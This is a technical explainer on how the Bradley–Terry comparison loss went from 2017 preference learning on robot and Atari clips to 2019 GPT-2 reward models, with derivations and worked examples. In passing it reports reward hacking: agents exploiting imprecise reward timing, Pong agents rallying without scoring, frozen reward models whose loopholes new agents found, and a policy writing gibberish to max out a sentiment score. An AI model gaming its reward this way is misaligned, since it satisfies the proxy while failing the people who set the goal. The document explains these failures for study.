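# How the Bradley–Terry comparison loss moved from control clips to language-model reward models

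## Comparisons, rewards and episodes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system for a task whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. People compare two of the system's outputs and pick the better one. Engineers fit a neural network, the reward model, so that its scores agree with those choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the system to produce outputs that score highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this with simulated robots and Atari games, where people compared short video clips. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did it with a language model, where people compared passages of text. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, as Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement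 Learning from Human Feedback*.

These systems are based on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of taste tests, and a loss function that follows from it. Explaining how the formula applies to robots or text requires defining a few terms first.

### A robot's episode

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time and learns by trial and error. The agent might be a simulated one-legged robot learning to hop. The *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, and OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* gives a robot's joint angles and velocities as an example. The agent often receives only a partial description, called an *observation*, such as a camera image. The *action* is what the agent does next, which for the hopping robot is a set of torques at the joints. The simulator then computes the next state. This transition is deterministic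 if the state and action fully determine the next state, and stochastic if they determine only the probabilities of possible next states.

A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In current work it is a neural network. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, and many papers call it a trajectory.

The *reward* is a number attached to each step. For hopping, a programmer might use forward speed, with a penalty for falling over. The *return*, which the learning algorithm tries to maximize, is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Some versions discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three rewards of 1 in a row come to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Ziegler and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 for text, so later rewards are not discounted.

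Lastly, the *value function*, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return an agent should expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows policy $\pi$. Reward covers only the current step. A robot that crouches before a leap earns almost no reward at that step, because it is not moving forward, but the crouch is a high-value state. A robot falling on its face at speed earns a high reward at that step but can expect little afterwards. The *optimal advantage* of an action is the return it would lead to minus the return from the best available action, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards in both cases. If the best action would lead to a return of 10 and another to a return of 7, their optimal advantages are 0 and −3.

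### A language model's episode

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, which Ziegler and colleagues write as

$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{0 \le k < n} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1}).$$

When the text begins with a prompt $x$, the same network gives any response $y$ the probability $\rho(y \mid x) = \rho(xy)/\rho(x)$. These probabilities define a stochastic policy without any addition to the network.

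The other terms carry over too, as *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old state with that token appended, so the only randomness is in the policy's choice of token. If the prompt is "After lunch the rain" and the model produces "stopped", the next state is always "After lunch the rain stopped". The episode ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token, and *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) adds a maximum length after which generation stops anyway. If the model gives "stopped" a probability of 0.2, then "early" 0.1, then the end token 0.5, the whole response has probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01.

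These episodes can be short, but each step has many possible actions. In their experiments on text style, Ziegler and colleagues had the model write 24 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 50,257.

The language model lacks a reward. A program can measure a hopping robot's speed, but there is no such number for a token in the middle of a sentence. Once a reward exists, a half-written response also has a value, which is the return expected by the time the policy finishes it.

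The *bandit formulation* describes the same process much more coarsely, treating the whole response as a single action that ends the episode. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this view as having no states or transitions, only a set of possible responses with one reward each. For 24-token responses, that set has about $10^{113}$ members. According to the survey, the main attraction of this view is that the underlying process has deterministic transitions, so there is nothing about the environment to explore. Lambert similarly contrasts instruction fine-tuning, which updates the model token by token towards example answers, with RLHF, which tunes whole responses.

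### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains that his interest began with sensory testing, where people judge taste or smell and there is no natural scale to measure on. (Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess players in 1929.) Each item $i$ has a positive worth $p_i$, and the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is

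$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

One of Bradley's examples is a taste test of four variants of a product, with 372 comparisons. The fitted worths of variants 1 to 4 are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Variant 2 should beat variant 1 with probability 0.519/(0.519 + 0.108) = 0.83, and the tasters chose it in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. Nobody compared variant 3 with variant 4, but the formula still gives variant 3 a 0.62 probability of winning. It can do this because it assumes that each item has a single worth. A reward model needs a similar ability to predict unseen comparisons, because during training it has to score a great deal of behaviour that no person has looked at.

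The assumption can fail. Four items make six pairs, so a model with a separate probability for each pair would have six free parameters. Bradley–Terry has only three, because it gives each item a worth and only the ratios of the four worths matter. It cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It also treats the judges as one person. Bradley reports two judges who tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets. One judge preferred diet 1 in one comparison out of ten, the other in seven out of ten. Pooling their choices gives worths of 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33 for the three diets, which describe neither judge well. Bradley adds, however, that in his experience with food and consumer testing the model usually fits well.

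A neural network can output any number, positive or negative, so a form without the positivity condition is handier. Write $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is an unrestricted *score*, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the probability that one beats the other.

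### The comparison loss

The model so far runs from scores to choices. Training has to go the other way: the choices are known and the scores are not. Suppose people have made a number of independent choices, and write $r_w$ for the score of the chosen item and $r_l$ for the score of the rejected one. The probability of all the choices together is the product of the terms $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, and the best scores are the ones that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximising into minimising. Each choice then contributes

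$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l),$$

which is the *comparison loss*. In a reward model the scores are not separate numbers, one for each item. A network with weights $\theta$ computes them, for text as $r_\theta(x, y)$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to bring the average loss down.

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his book, points out that maximising the average probability of the observed choices is a different objective from maximising their average log probability. Suppose one set of scores gives two observed choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5. The averages are equal, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25. The logarithmic objective depends on the product, so it favours the second set, which explains the choices far better.

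Suppose two items have scores of 1.0 and 0.0. The probability that a person picks the first item is $e^1/(e^1 + e^0)$ = 2.718/3.718 = 0.73. Using natural logarithms, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person picks the first item and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they pick the second.

| Score gap | Probability of choosing the higher-scored item | Loss if the person chooses it | Loss if the person chooses the other |
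|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap $r_w - r_l$ is $-(1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l))$. Each choice therefore pushes the chosen item's score up relative to the other's, with a strength equal to the probability the model had assigned to the opposite choice. If the two items score 1.0 and 0.0, that strength is 0.27 when the person picks the first and 0.73 when the person picks the second. A choice the model predicted with near certainty hardly changes the weights.

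Replacing the scores 1.0 and 0.0 with 101 and 100 leaves the probability at 0.73 and the loss at 0.31, because only the difference between the scores enters the formula. No number of comparisons can therefore show where zero lies. (In terms of worths, every $p_i$ can be multiplied by the same number, and Bradley removes this freedom by requiring the worths to sum to 1.) Practitioners fix the position by convention. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to a mean of zero, noting that "the position of the rewards is underdetermined", and Ziegler and colleagues normalised theirs to mean 0 and variance 1. Doubling both scores does change the probability, from 0.73 to 0.88, because it doubles the difference.

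Comparisons constrain rewards even less for text. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves every loss unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues rely on a similar cancellation in their derivations. So if a reward model gives 3 to a poem and 1 to a recipe, written for different prompts, the comparisons are no evidence that the poem is better.

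### Why people compare instead of rating

Ratings would avoid this gap, because someone who gives the poem 8 out of 10 and the recipe 6 has placed both on one scale. But it is hard to get people to use such a scale consistently.

Christiano and colleagues say they used comparisons mainly because people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks and on novel behaviours such as backflips. They also tested both methods with a simulated judge that had access to the true reward. The judge either indicated which clip was better or supplied each clip's true total reward, which the reward model learned to predict. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much that it is hard to predict. In the Atari games, the researchers had clipped the rewards, so the model in effect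 had to predict only their sign. The two methods performed quite differently on these games, but neither was consistently better.

A simulated judge is always consistent, though, so the test can't show whether people rate consistently. It shows only that comparisons make learning easier when rewards vary widely in size. The 2017 paper's evidence about people's consistency is its authors' experience of collecting labels.

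Ziegler and colleagues had the same experience with text. In early experiments, people found it hard to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and tests on synthetic tasks showed comparisons to be "almost as useful" as ratings. Some loss is expected, since a choice between two items carries at most one bit of information and a reliable rating could carry more. Comparisons are still worth using because reliable ratings are hard to get.

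### The score of a thing with many steps

In a taste test of pork, each slice has its own worth. A clip of a hopping robot contains many states and actions, and a response contains many tokens, but a person comparing two clips or two responses makes a single choice between them. The Bradley–Terry formula needs one number for each clip or response and does not specify how to compute it. Christiano and colleagues used the sum of the rewards at each step of the clip, while Ziegler and colleagues used a single score for the entire response.

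Adding a constant to the reward at every step can affect clips and responses differently. If the constant is 0.1, the difference between the total rewards of two clips of equal length doesn't change. But if 0.1 is added to the reward for every token in two responses, one of 50 tokens and one of 30, the difference between their totals shifts by 2.0 in favour of the longer response, which multiplies its odds of winning by more than seven. This can't happen when each response gets a single score, because there are no per-token rewards to add to. People who watch a robot may also be judging how far its behaviour falls short of the best it could have done, rather than adding up rewards, so it is an open question what the score measures when people compare things made of many steps.

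## Video clips of robots and Atari games, 2017

Christiano and colleagues gave every step of a clip its own reward and used the sum as the clip's score. A clip, or *segment*, is a short sequence of observations and actions. A neural network $\hat r$ takes one observation and one action and outputs a number, and the total of these numbers over the clip is its *partial return*. It is partial because it leaves out everything before the clip starts and after it stops. Write $c^1$ and $c^2$ for two clips. Putting their partial returns into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the paper's Equation 1:

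$$\hat P[c^1 \succ c^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

In the formula, only the total reward of each clip affects a person's choice. This is called the *partial-return assumption*. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) later challenged it.

The person watching could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers threw out the "can't tell" answers and stored each of the others as two weights, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$. These are 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if they chose the second, and 0.5 each for a tie. The loss over the set $D$ of stored answers is

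$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(c^1, c^2, \mu) \in D} \Big[ \mu(1) \log \hat P[c^1 \succ c^2] + \mu(2) \log \hat P[c^2 \succ c^1] \Big].$$

When the person picks a clip, one of the two terms disappears and the other is the comparison loss. For a tie, both terms remain at half weight, and the loss is lowest (0.69) when the two partial returns are equal, so training on ties pulls them together. Ties are fairly common in Atari games, where two short clips may both contain no points.

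Suppose each clip has three steps. The network assigns rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the steps of the first clip, and 0.9, −0.4 and −0.5 to those of the second. The sums are 1.0 and 0.0, so the first clip again has a 0.73 probability of winning. Any other three rewards for the first clip that add up to 1.0, such as −5, 3 and 3, would give the same prediction.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted this probability before computing the loss, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a direct follow-up, gives the adjusted probability as $0.9\hat P + 0.05$, which in the example is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71.

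The adjustment makes little difference here, but it matters much more when an answer contradicts a large gap between the two sums. If a person picks a clip whose sum is 4 lower than the other's, the unadjusted loss pushes the sums towards that answer with a strength of 0.98, and the adjusted loss with a strength of 0.24. At a gap of 10, the adjusted strength is below 0.001, so the answer is in effect treated as a mistake. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% among their labellers. The 2017 assumption that 10% of answers are random implies mistakes in 5% of easy comparisons, at the low end of that range, because half of random answers are right by luck.

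### How one answer trains many steps

The answer concerns a whole clip, but the network has to learn a reward for each step. Differentiating the unadjusted loss for one comparison with respect to the reward at step $t$ of the first clip gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{loss}}{\partial \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)} = \hat P[c^1 \succ c^2] - \mu(1).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $t$, so every step in the clip gets the same push. Steps in the other clip get an equal push in the opposite direction. If the person in the example picks the first clip, training pushes each of its three rewards up with a strength of 0.27 and each of the second clip's rewards down with the same strength. That includes the 0.9, which was higher than anything in the first clip. (The allowance for random answers changes 0.27 to 0.25, but the push is still the same for every step.)

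The network can learn to distinguish good steps from bad ones only because similar steps appear in many clips. Suppose a robot's steps are all leaps, glides or stumbles, and each kind starts with a reward of 0. A person prefers a clip with a leap and a glide to a clip with a stumble and a glide. The training update raises the leap's reward and lowers the stumble's, but leaves the glide's unchanged because the glide appears in both clips and the two effects cancel. A real network computes every reward with the same weights instead of storing one for each kind of step, so an update from one clip also affects the rewards of similar steps in others.

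Comparisons between clips sometimes can't determine how much reward each movement should get. If a crouch comes before every leap and both always fall inside the same clip, any division of the reward between them fits people's choices equally well. Comparisons can separate the two only if some clips start or end between them.

Giving the crouch some of the credit can help, because an agent that has not yet learned to leap then gets a reward for preparing to. Christiano and colleagues were surprised to find that robots trained on 1,400 simulated answers did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward is positive for any behaviour that usually leads to high reward. Equal pushes on neighbouring steps would tend to produce such a reward. In the conference version of the paper, they add that the relative scale of the rewards or a detail of the reinforcement-learning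 algorithm might also explain the difference. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work, also describes agents in Breakout and Pong as anticipating rewards.

A drawback of learning rewards from clip comparisons is that the rewards are poorly timed. Ibarz and colleagues compared learned and true rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. In Qbert, a game about changing the colour of tiles by hopping on them, a reward model trained on human answers could not reliably distinguish one new tile from two over 25 steps, but its totals over 1,000 steps followed the game's score well. An agent trying to maximise its total reward over many steps can do well with such a model, but Ibarz and colleagues found that agents in some games exploited the imprecise timing.

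Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a more extreme case. For a simulated robot arm closing a box, the learned rewards were almost flat within each clip, though the true reward varied. The loss pushes two clips' summed rewards apart more weakly as the gap grows, though Gao and colleagues overstate this when they argue that the push stops once the preferred clip has the higher sum. But the loss pushes equally on every step's reward within a clip, so with only 100 or 200 comparisons, the steps could end up with nearly the same reward.

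Their remedy is to weight each step by its similarity to steps in an expert demonstration. With 100 comparisons, this raised the success rate at closing the box from 1.6% to 46.8%. For pulling a lever, the rates were 98.0% and 98.4%, so the standard method sometimes works well. Some of the improvement on the box may come simply from having a demonstration, which the standard method lacks.

### Three processes at once

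Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to maximise the sum of the predicted rewards.
2. Software selects pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. A training program fits the reward model to the answers collected so far.

Policy training, human comparison and reward-model training all run at the same time. The person compares clips of the policy's recorded behaviour, the reward model trains on the person's answers, and the policy trains on rewards from the updated model.

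The policy therefore learns from a reward that keeps changing. The researchers chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, because they had worked with changing rewards before. Ibarz and colleagues later had comparable success with an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, so policy gradients don't seem to have been essential.

A quarter of the robot comparisons, and the first 500 for each Atari game, showed the behaviour of an untrained policy. Later comparisons came less and less often but continued throughout training so that the reward model could adapt to new behaviour. For Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, which gave recent behaviour more weight.

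The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement. The researchers normalised each network's output and averaged the three. The final rewards had a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. This rescaling does not change which policy earns the most reward, but reinforcement-learning algorithms are sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

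The software also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three networks' predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than picking pairs at random and went back to a single network.

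Averaging may also help when a finished reward model is used to train a new agent. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained reward models in a small simulated world with two rooms, then used each one to train a new agent from scratch. Every new agent did at least as well as the original when the reward model averaged five networks, but many did much worse when it was a single network. Single networks gave wrongly high rewards in the room that the original agent had rarely visited, and averaging reduced these errors. The world was very simple, though, and McKinney and colleagues caution that averaging may not work as well at larger scale.

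### The conditions of the comparison

Several features of the 2017 set-up made sums of rewards easier to work with, and most of them do not hold for text.

Both clips in a pair had the same length, so a constant added to the reward at every step cancelled out when they were compared. Robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and Atari clips lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. Two language-model responses to the same prompt usually differ in length, so the constant would not cancel out.

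Christiano and colleagues note that the clips "almost never start from the same state", because the researchers did not assume they could reset the simulator to any state they liked. One clip might show a player about to score and the other a player in trouble. Two responses to the same prompt do start from the same state, and some later methods depend on this. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) point out in *SP3O* that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, was designed for complete episodes that start from the same state.

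To deal with the different starts, people were instructed to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only what they saw in it. For Atari, they were to ignore how many lives the player had left and how advanced the level was. If a clip began after the player had died, they were to treat it as average play. People were therefore instructed to judge clips roughly as Equation 1 assumes.

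The instructions were compatible with summing rewards over the steps of a clip, though this is not always obvious. In one task a robot arm has to reach a red dot, and people learned from the instructions that being near the dot for a while and then far from it is worse than staying at an intermediate distance. A sum gives the same ranking if the penalty at each step grows faster than the distance. With a squared penalty, distances of 0 and 2 give a total penalty of 0 + 4 = 4, while two steps at distance 1 give 1 + 1 = 2.

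Equation 1 has no discounting, so an event counts the same at the start of a clip as at the end. Christiano and colleagues did discount when training the policy, and they say in a footnote that discounting in the comparison, or inferring the human's own discount function, would also be reasonable. It would change little in clips this short, because with the Atari discount factor of 0.99, the last of 25 steps would still count 79% as much as the first. When a preference model gives a whole text response a single score, it has no separate steps within the response to discount.

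Christiano and colleagues also removed variable-length episodes. Normally an episode ends when a robot falls over or a game is lost, and an agent can learn something about its goal from those endings without seeing any reward. For the robots, they replaced the ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn. The Atari games still reset, but the agent received no signal that a life or a game had ended. Fixed lengths also make it safe to shift all the rewards to a mean of zero. If an agent could end its own episodes, as a language model does when it ends its response, adding a constant to every step would give it a reason to prolong them or cut them short.

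Finally, the reward depended on little information. For the robots it was a function of one observation and one action, and for Atari a function of the last four frames. Another footnote covers the case where the agent sees only part of the world. The reward could then depend on the whole sequence of observations, using a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. A text reward model that reads a complete response before scoring it is closer to this version than to the one in Equation 1.

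### What the agents learned

The first tests used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human answers were enough to train an agent that nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as those from a simulated judge to equally useful. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers did better than simulated ones, apparently because people were told to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. The evidence for human answers is weaker than for simulated ones, because each human result comes from a single run and one of the paper's authors supplied the answers for two of the tasks.

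The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human answers for each. In most of them, agents trained on human answers did about as well as those trained on simulated answers, or slightly worse. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human answers beat the one trained on the true score. The true-score agent rarely managed to overtake another car by chance, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even the agents trained on simulated answers never matched those trained on the true score.

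Comparing two clips took three to five seconds on average, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost only about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, but 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of that number, so the reward model had to generalise to the rest.

The researchers also tried tasks with no existing reward function. The one-legged Hopper learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat, from about 900 answers and less than an hour of human time. In that time, it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's post. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 answers, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers gave these answers themselves.

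A backflip takes many steps, but a reward for single steps can produce one. OpenAI's post includes a reward function that its staff wrote by hand in about two hours. At each step, it multiplies the robot's backward rolling speed by a factor that increases with its height and other quantities. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards does backflips, though the post calls the result less elegant than the one from human feedback. The example shows that a sum over steps can describe at least some behaviour that people recognise only as a whole, though the learned reward need not have the same form.

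Qbert was the clearest failure. With human answers the agent never learned to beat the first level, although with simulated answers it eventually did nearly as well as the agent trained on the true score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and hard to judge. A follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation, because it also used 25-step clips and human answers worked about as well as simulated ones on Qbert. But their agent also had expert demonstrations and used a different learning algorithm, so short clips could still have been the obstacle in 2017.

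### Frames, clips and continuing feedback

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. In one of these *ablations*, the simulated judge compared single frames instead of clips. They tried this only on the robots, because the Atari reward model needs several frames as input. Performance was much worse with the same number of comparisons, and matching the original results would have taken many more.

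Comparisons of longer clips gave more useful information per clip but less per frame, because a person gives only one answer however much behaviour the clips contain. Even with very short clips, people needed some time to work out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. The limit of one to two seconds therefore came from how quickly people can take in a scene, and Equation 1 does not require it.

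Assmus and colleagues analyse a related trade-off in a system that needs no reward model. Their simulated judge adds up the rewards in a clip and also estimates how well the agent will do afterwards, with an error of at most $\nu$. If the judge watches $N$ steps in total, in clips of $L$ steps, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the error in estimating the policy's value is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}.$$

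As $L$ grows, the first term increases because fewer clips fit into the same $N$ steps, and the second decreases because the judge's guess about the future concerns later steps, which count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, going from 5 steps to 50 multiplies the first term by 3.2 and the second by 0.64. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best clip length increased with the number of steps the judge could watch. The bound does not apply directly to the 2017 system, where people were told to ignore the future. The tests also used a simulated judge, which, unlike a person, needs no time to understand a scene. Knox and colleagues also used simulated preferences to test segments of 1 to 20 steps, and found that longer segments improved learning in some experiments but not in others.

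Another ablation collected all the answers at the start of training. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the early clips had not covered, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward there. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that a reward model without new feedback may overestimate the reward in unfamiliar situations, which leads the agent towards them.

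A reward model can mislead a new agent even if the original agent trained with it plays well. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents. In three of their nine games, the new agents did much worse than the originals, finding loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score fell. McKinney and colleagues found that when their original agent practised more between rounds of comparisons, it performed better, but new agents trained with its reward model did worse. They suspect that nearly all the clips by then showed good behaviour, so the reward model was trained on few examples of the clumsy behaviour a new agent starts with.

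## Text continuations and first summaries, 2019

Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on both the 2017 paper and the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. The plan was the same, but the policy was now the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model. Its four tasks were to continue a book passage in a positive tone, continue one with vivid physical description, summarise news articles, and summarise Reddit posts.

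### One score for a prompt and its continuation

In 2017 a clip's score was a sum of rewards, one for each step. In 2019 the reward model read a prompt $x$ and a complete continuation $y$ and produced one number, $r(x, y)$. Labellers also chose among four options instead of two. If $b$ is the option a labeller picks, the two losses for a single choice are

$$\text{2017:}\quad -\log \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^b_t, a^b_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

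$$\text{2019:}\quad -\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{e^{r(x, y_0)} + e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)} + e^{r(x, y_3)}}$$

The 2019 paper omits the minus sign from its loss. This must be a mistake, because minimising the expression as printed would lower the chosen option's score.

To compute $r(x, y)$, the researchers adapted the language model itself. At every token, GPT-2 produces an embedding, a list of 1,280 numbers from which it normally predicts the next token. The reward model replaces that prediction step with a linear layer, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The embedding at the last token depends on all the tokens before it, so a score computed there can reflect the whole text. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's code, the network outputs a number at each of the 88 positions in a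 style-task text, and the code keeps only the last.

A sum of rewards for separate words would give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. The 2017 reward had a similar limit, because it depended on so little of the clip at a time. A sum can still produce any score for the whole text if each token's reward may depend on everything before it, because each token can receive the change in score that it causes. Ziegler and colleagues' reward model gave the whole text a single score, so they no longer needed to assume anything about how a text's quality builds up from its parts. But the model gave no breakdown of that score.

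### Choosing among four

With only two options, the 2019 loss becomes

$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{e^{r(x, y_b)} + e^{r(x, y_l)}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_b) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $y_l$ is the rejected continuation. This is the comparison loss from the Bradley–Terry model. The four-way version, called a *softmax*, extends the same rule to more options. Christiano and colleagues had already described their own formula as a special case of a general choice rule from psychology, which they credit to Luce and Shepard.

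Suppose the four scores are 1, 0, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 5.09, so the predicted probabilities are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. If the labeller picks the second option, the loss is the negative log of that option's probability, or 1.63. Training then pushes the second score up with a strength of 0.80 and pushes each other score down with a strength equal to its predicted probability, so the first score falls the most.

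The softmax assumes that adding an option does not change the odds between the existing ones. Two-way choices do not test this assumption. If a labeller is evenly split between a cheerful continuation and a funny one, and the third option is a near copy of the funny one, the formula gives each a probability of one third. A real labeller would more likely still pick the cheerful one about half the time. Samples from one language model for the same prompt can easily be near copies.

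Labellers compared four options at a time because they had to read the prompt before judging anything, and four options gave more information per reading than two. Unlike the clips compared in 2017, all four options started from the same prompt.

The reward model also started with far more knowledge, because Ziegler and colleagues initialised it from the pretrained language model and used random weights only in the new linear layer. It had to be able to process language before it could learn from a few thousand choices. They also tried to use one network for both the reward model and the policy, but could not make this work. There were at most 60,000 human choices for learning the reward but two million episodes for the policy, so giving the reward enough training meant repeating the human data until the network overfitted.

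### The KL penalty

When the researchers trained a policy only to maximise a positive-sentiment score, it produced gibberish. In the published samples, it continues three unrelated passages with the same words, including "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The sentiment classifier that supplied the score gave this output a 99.97% probability of being positive.

The remedy was to subtract a penalty from the score. The policy $\pi$ trained on

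$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $\rho$ is the original language model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $\rho$ to $\pi$, a measure of how far the policy has moved. It is zero when the two models agree. The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over tokens, so the penalty still has the step-by-step form that the score has lost, and the code charges it token by token and adds the score at the last one.

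Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty. It encourages varied output, it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model trained, and in the style tasks it is part of the definition of the task, because labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The logarithm splits into $-\beta \log \pi$, which rewards variety, and $+\beta \log \rho$, which rewards text to which the original model assigns high probability. A second policy, trained with a bonus for randomness but no reference to $\rho$, also wrote gibberish.

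The penalty came from earlier work on music and chemistry. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on existing melodies, then used reinforcement learning to make its tunes follow rules of music theory. Hand-written rules cover only part of what makes a melody good, so they penalised divergence from a fixed copy of the original network to correct it without erasing what it had learned from real music. They applied the same method to text strings that describe drug-like molecules. Ziegler and colleagues used a learned reward instead of hand-written rules, but it was also an incomplete description of good text.

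#### The best policy under the penalty

For a given prompt, the policy that maximises the average of $R$ has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

It takes the original model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula to get $r = \beta \log(\pi_{\text{opt}}/\rho) + \beta \log Z$ and substitute this for $r$ in the average of $R$. The terms in $\rho$ cancel, which leaves

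$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{opt}}).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_{\text{opt}}$, so the maximum is at $\pi_{\text{opt}}$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof in an appendix, so the result is still in use.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible continuations. The original model gives the dull one a probability of 0.9 and the cheerful one 0.1, and their scores are 0 and 2. With $\beta$ = 4, the best policy picks the cheerful one with a probability of 15%. This rises to 45% with $\beta$ = 1 and 86% with $\beta$ = 0.5. As $\beta$ approaches zero, that probability approaches 100%.

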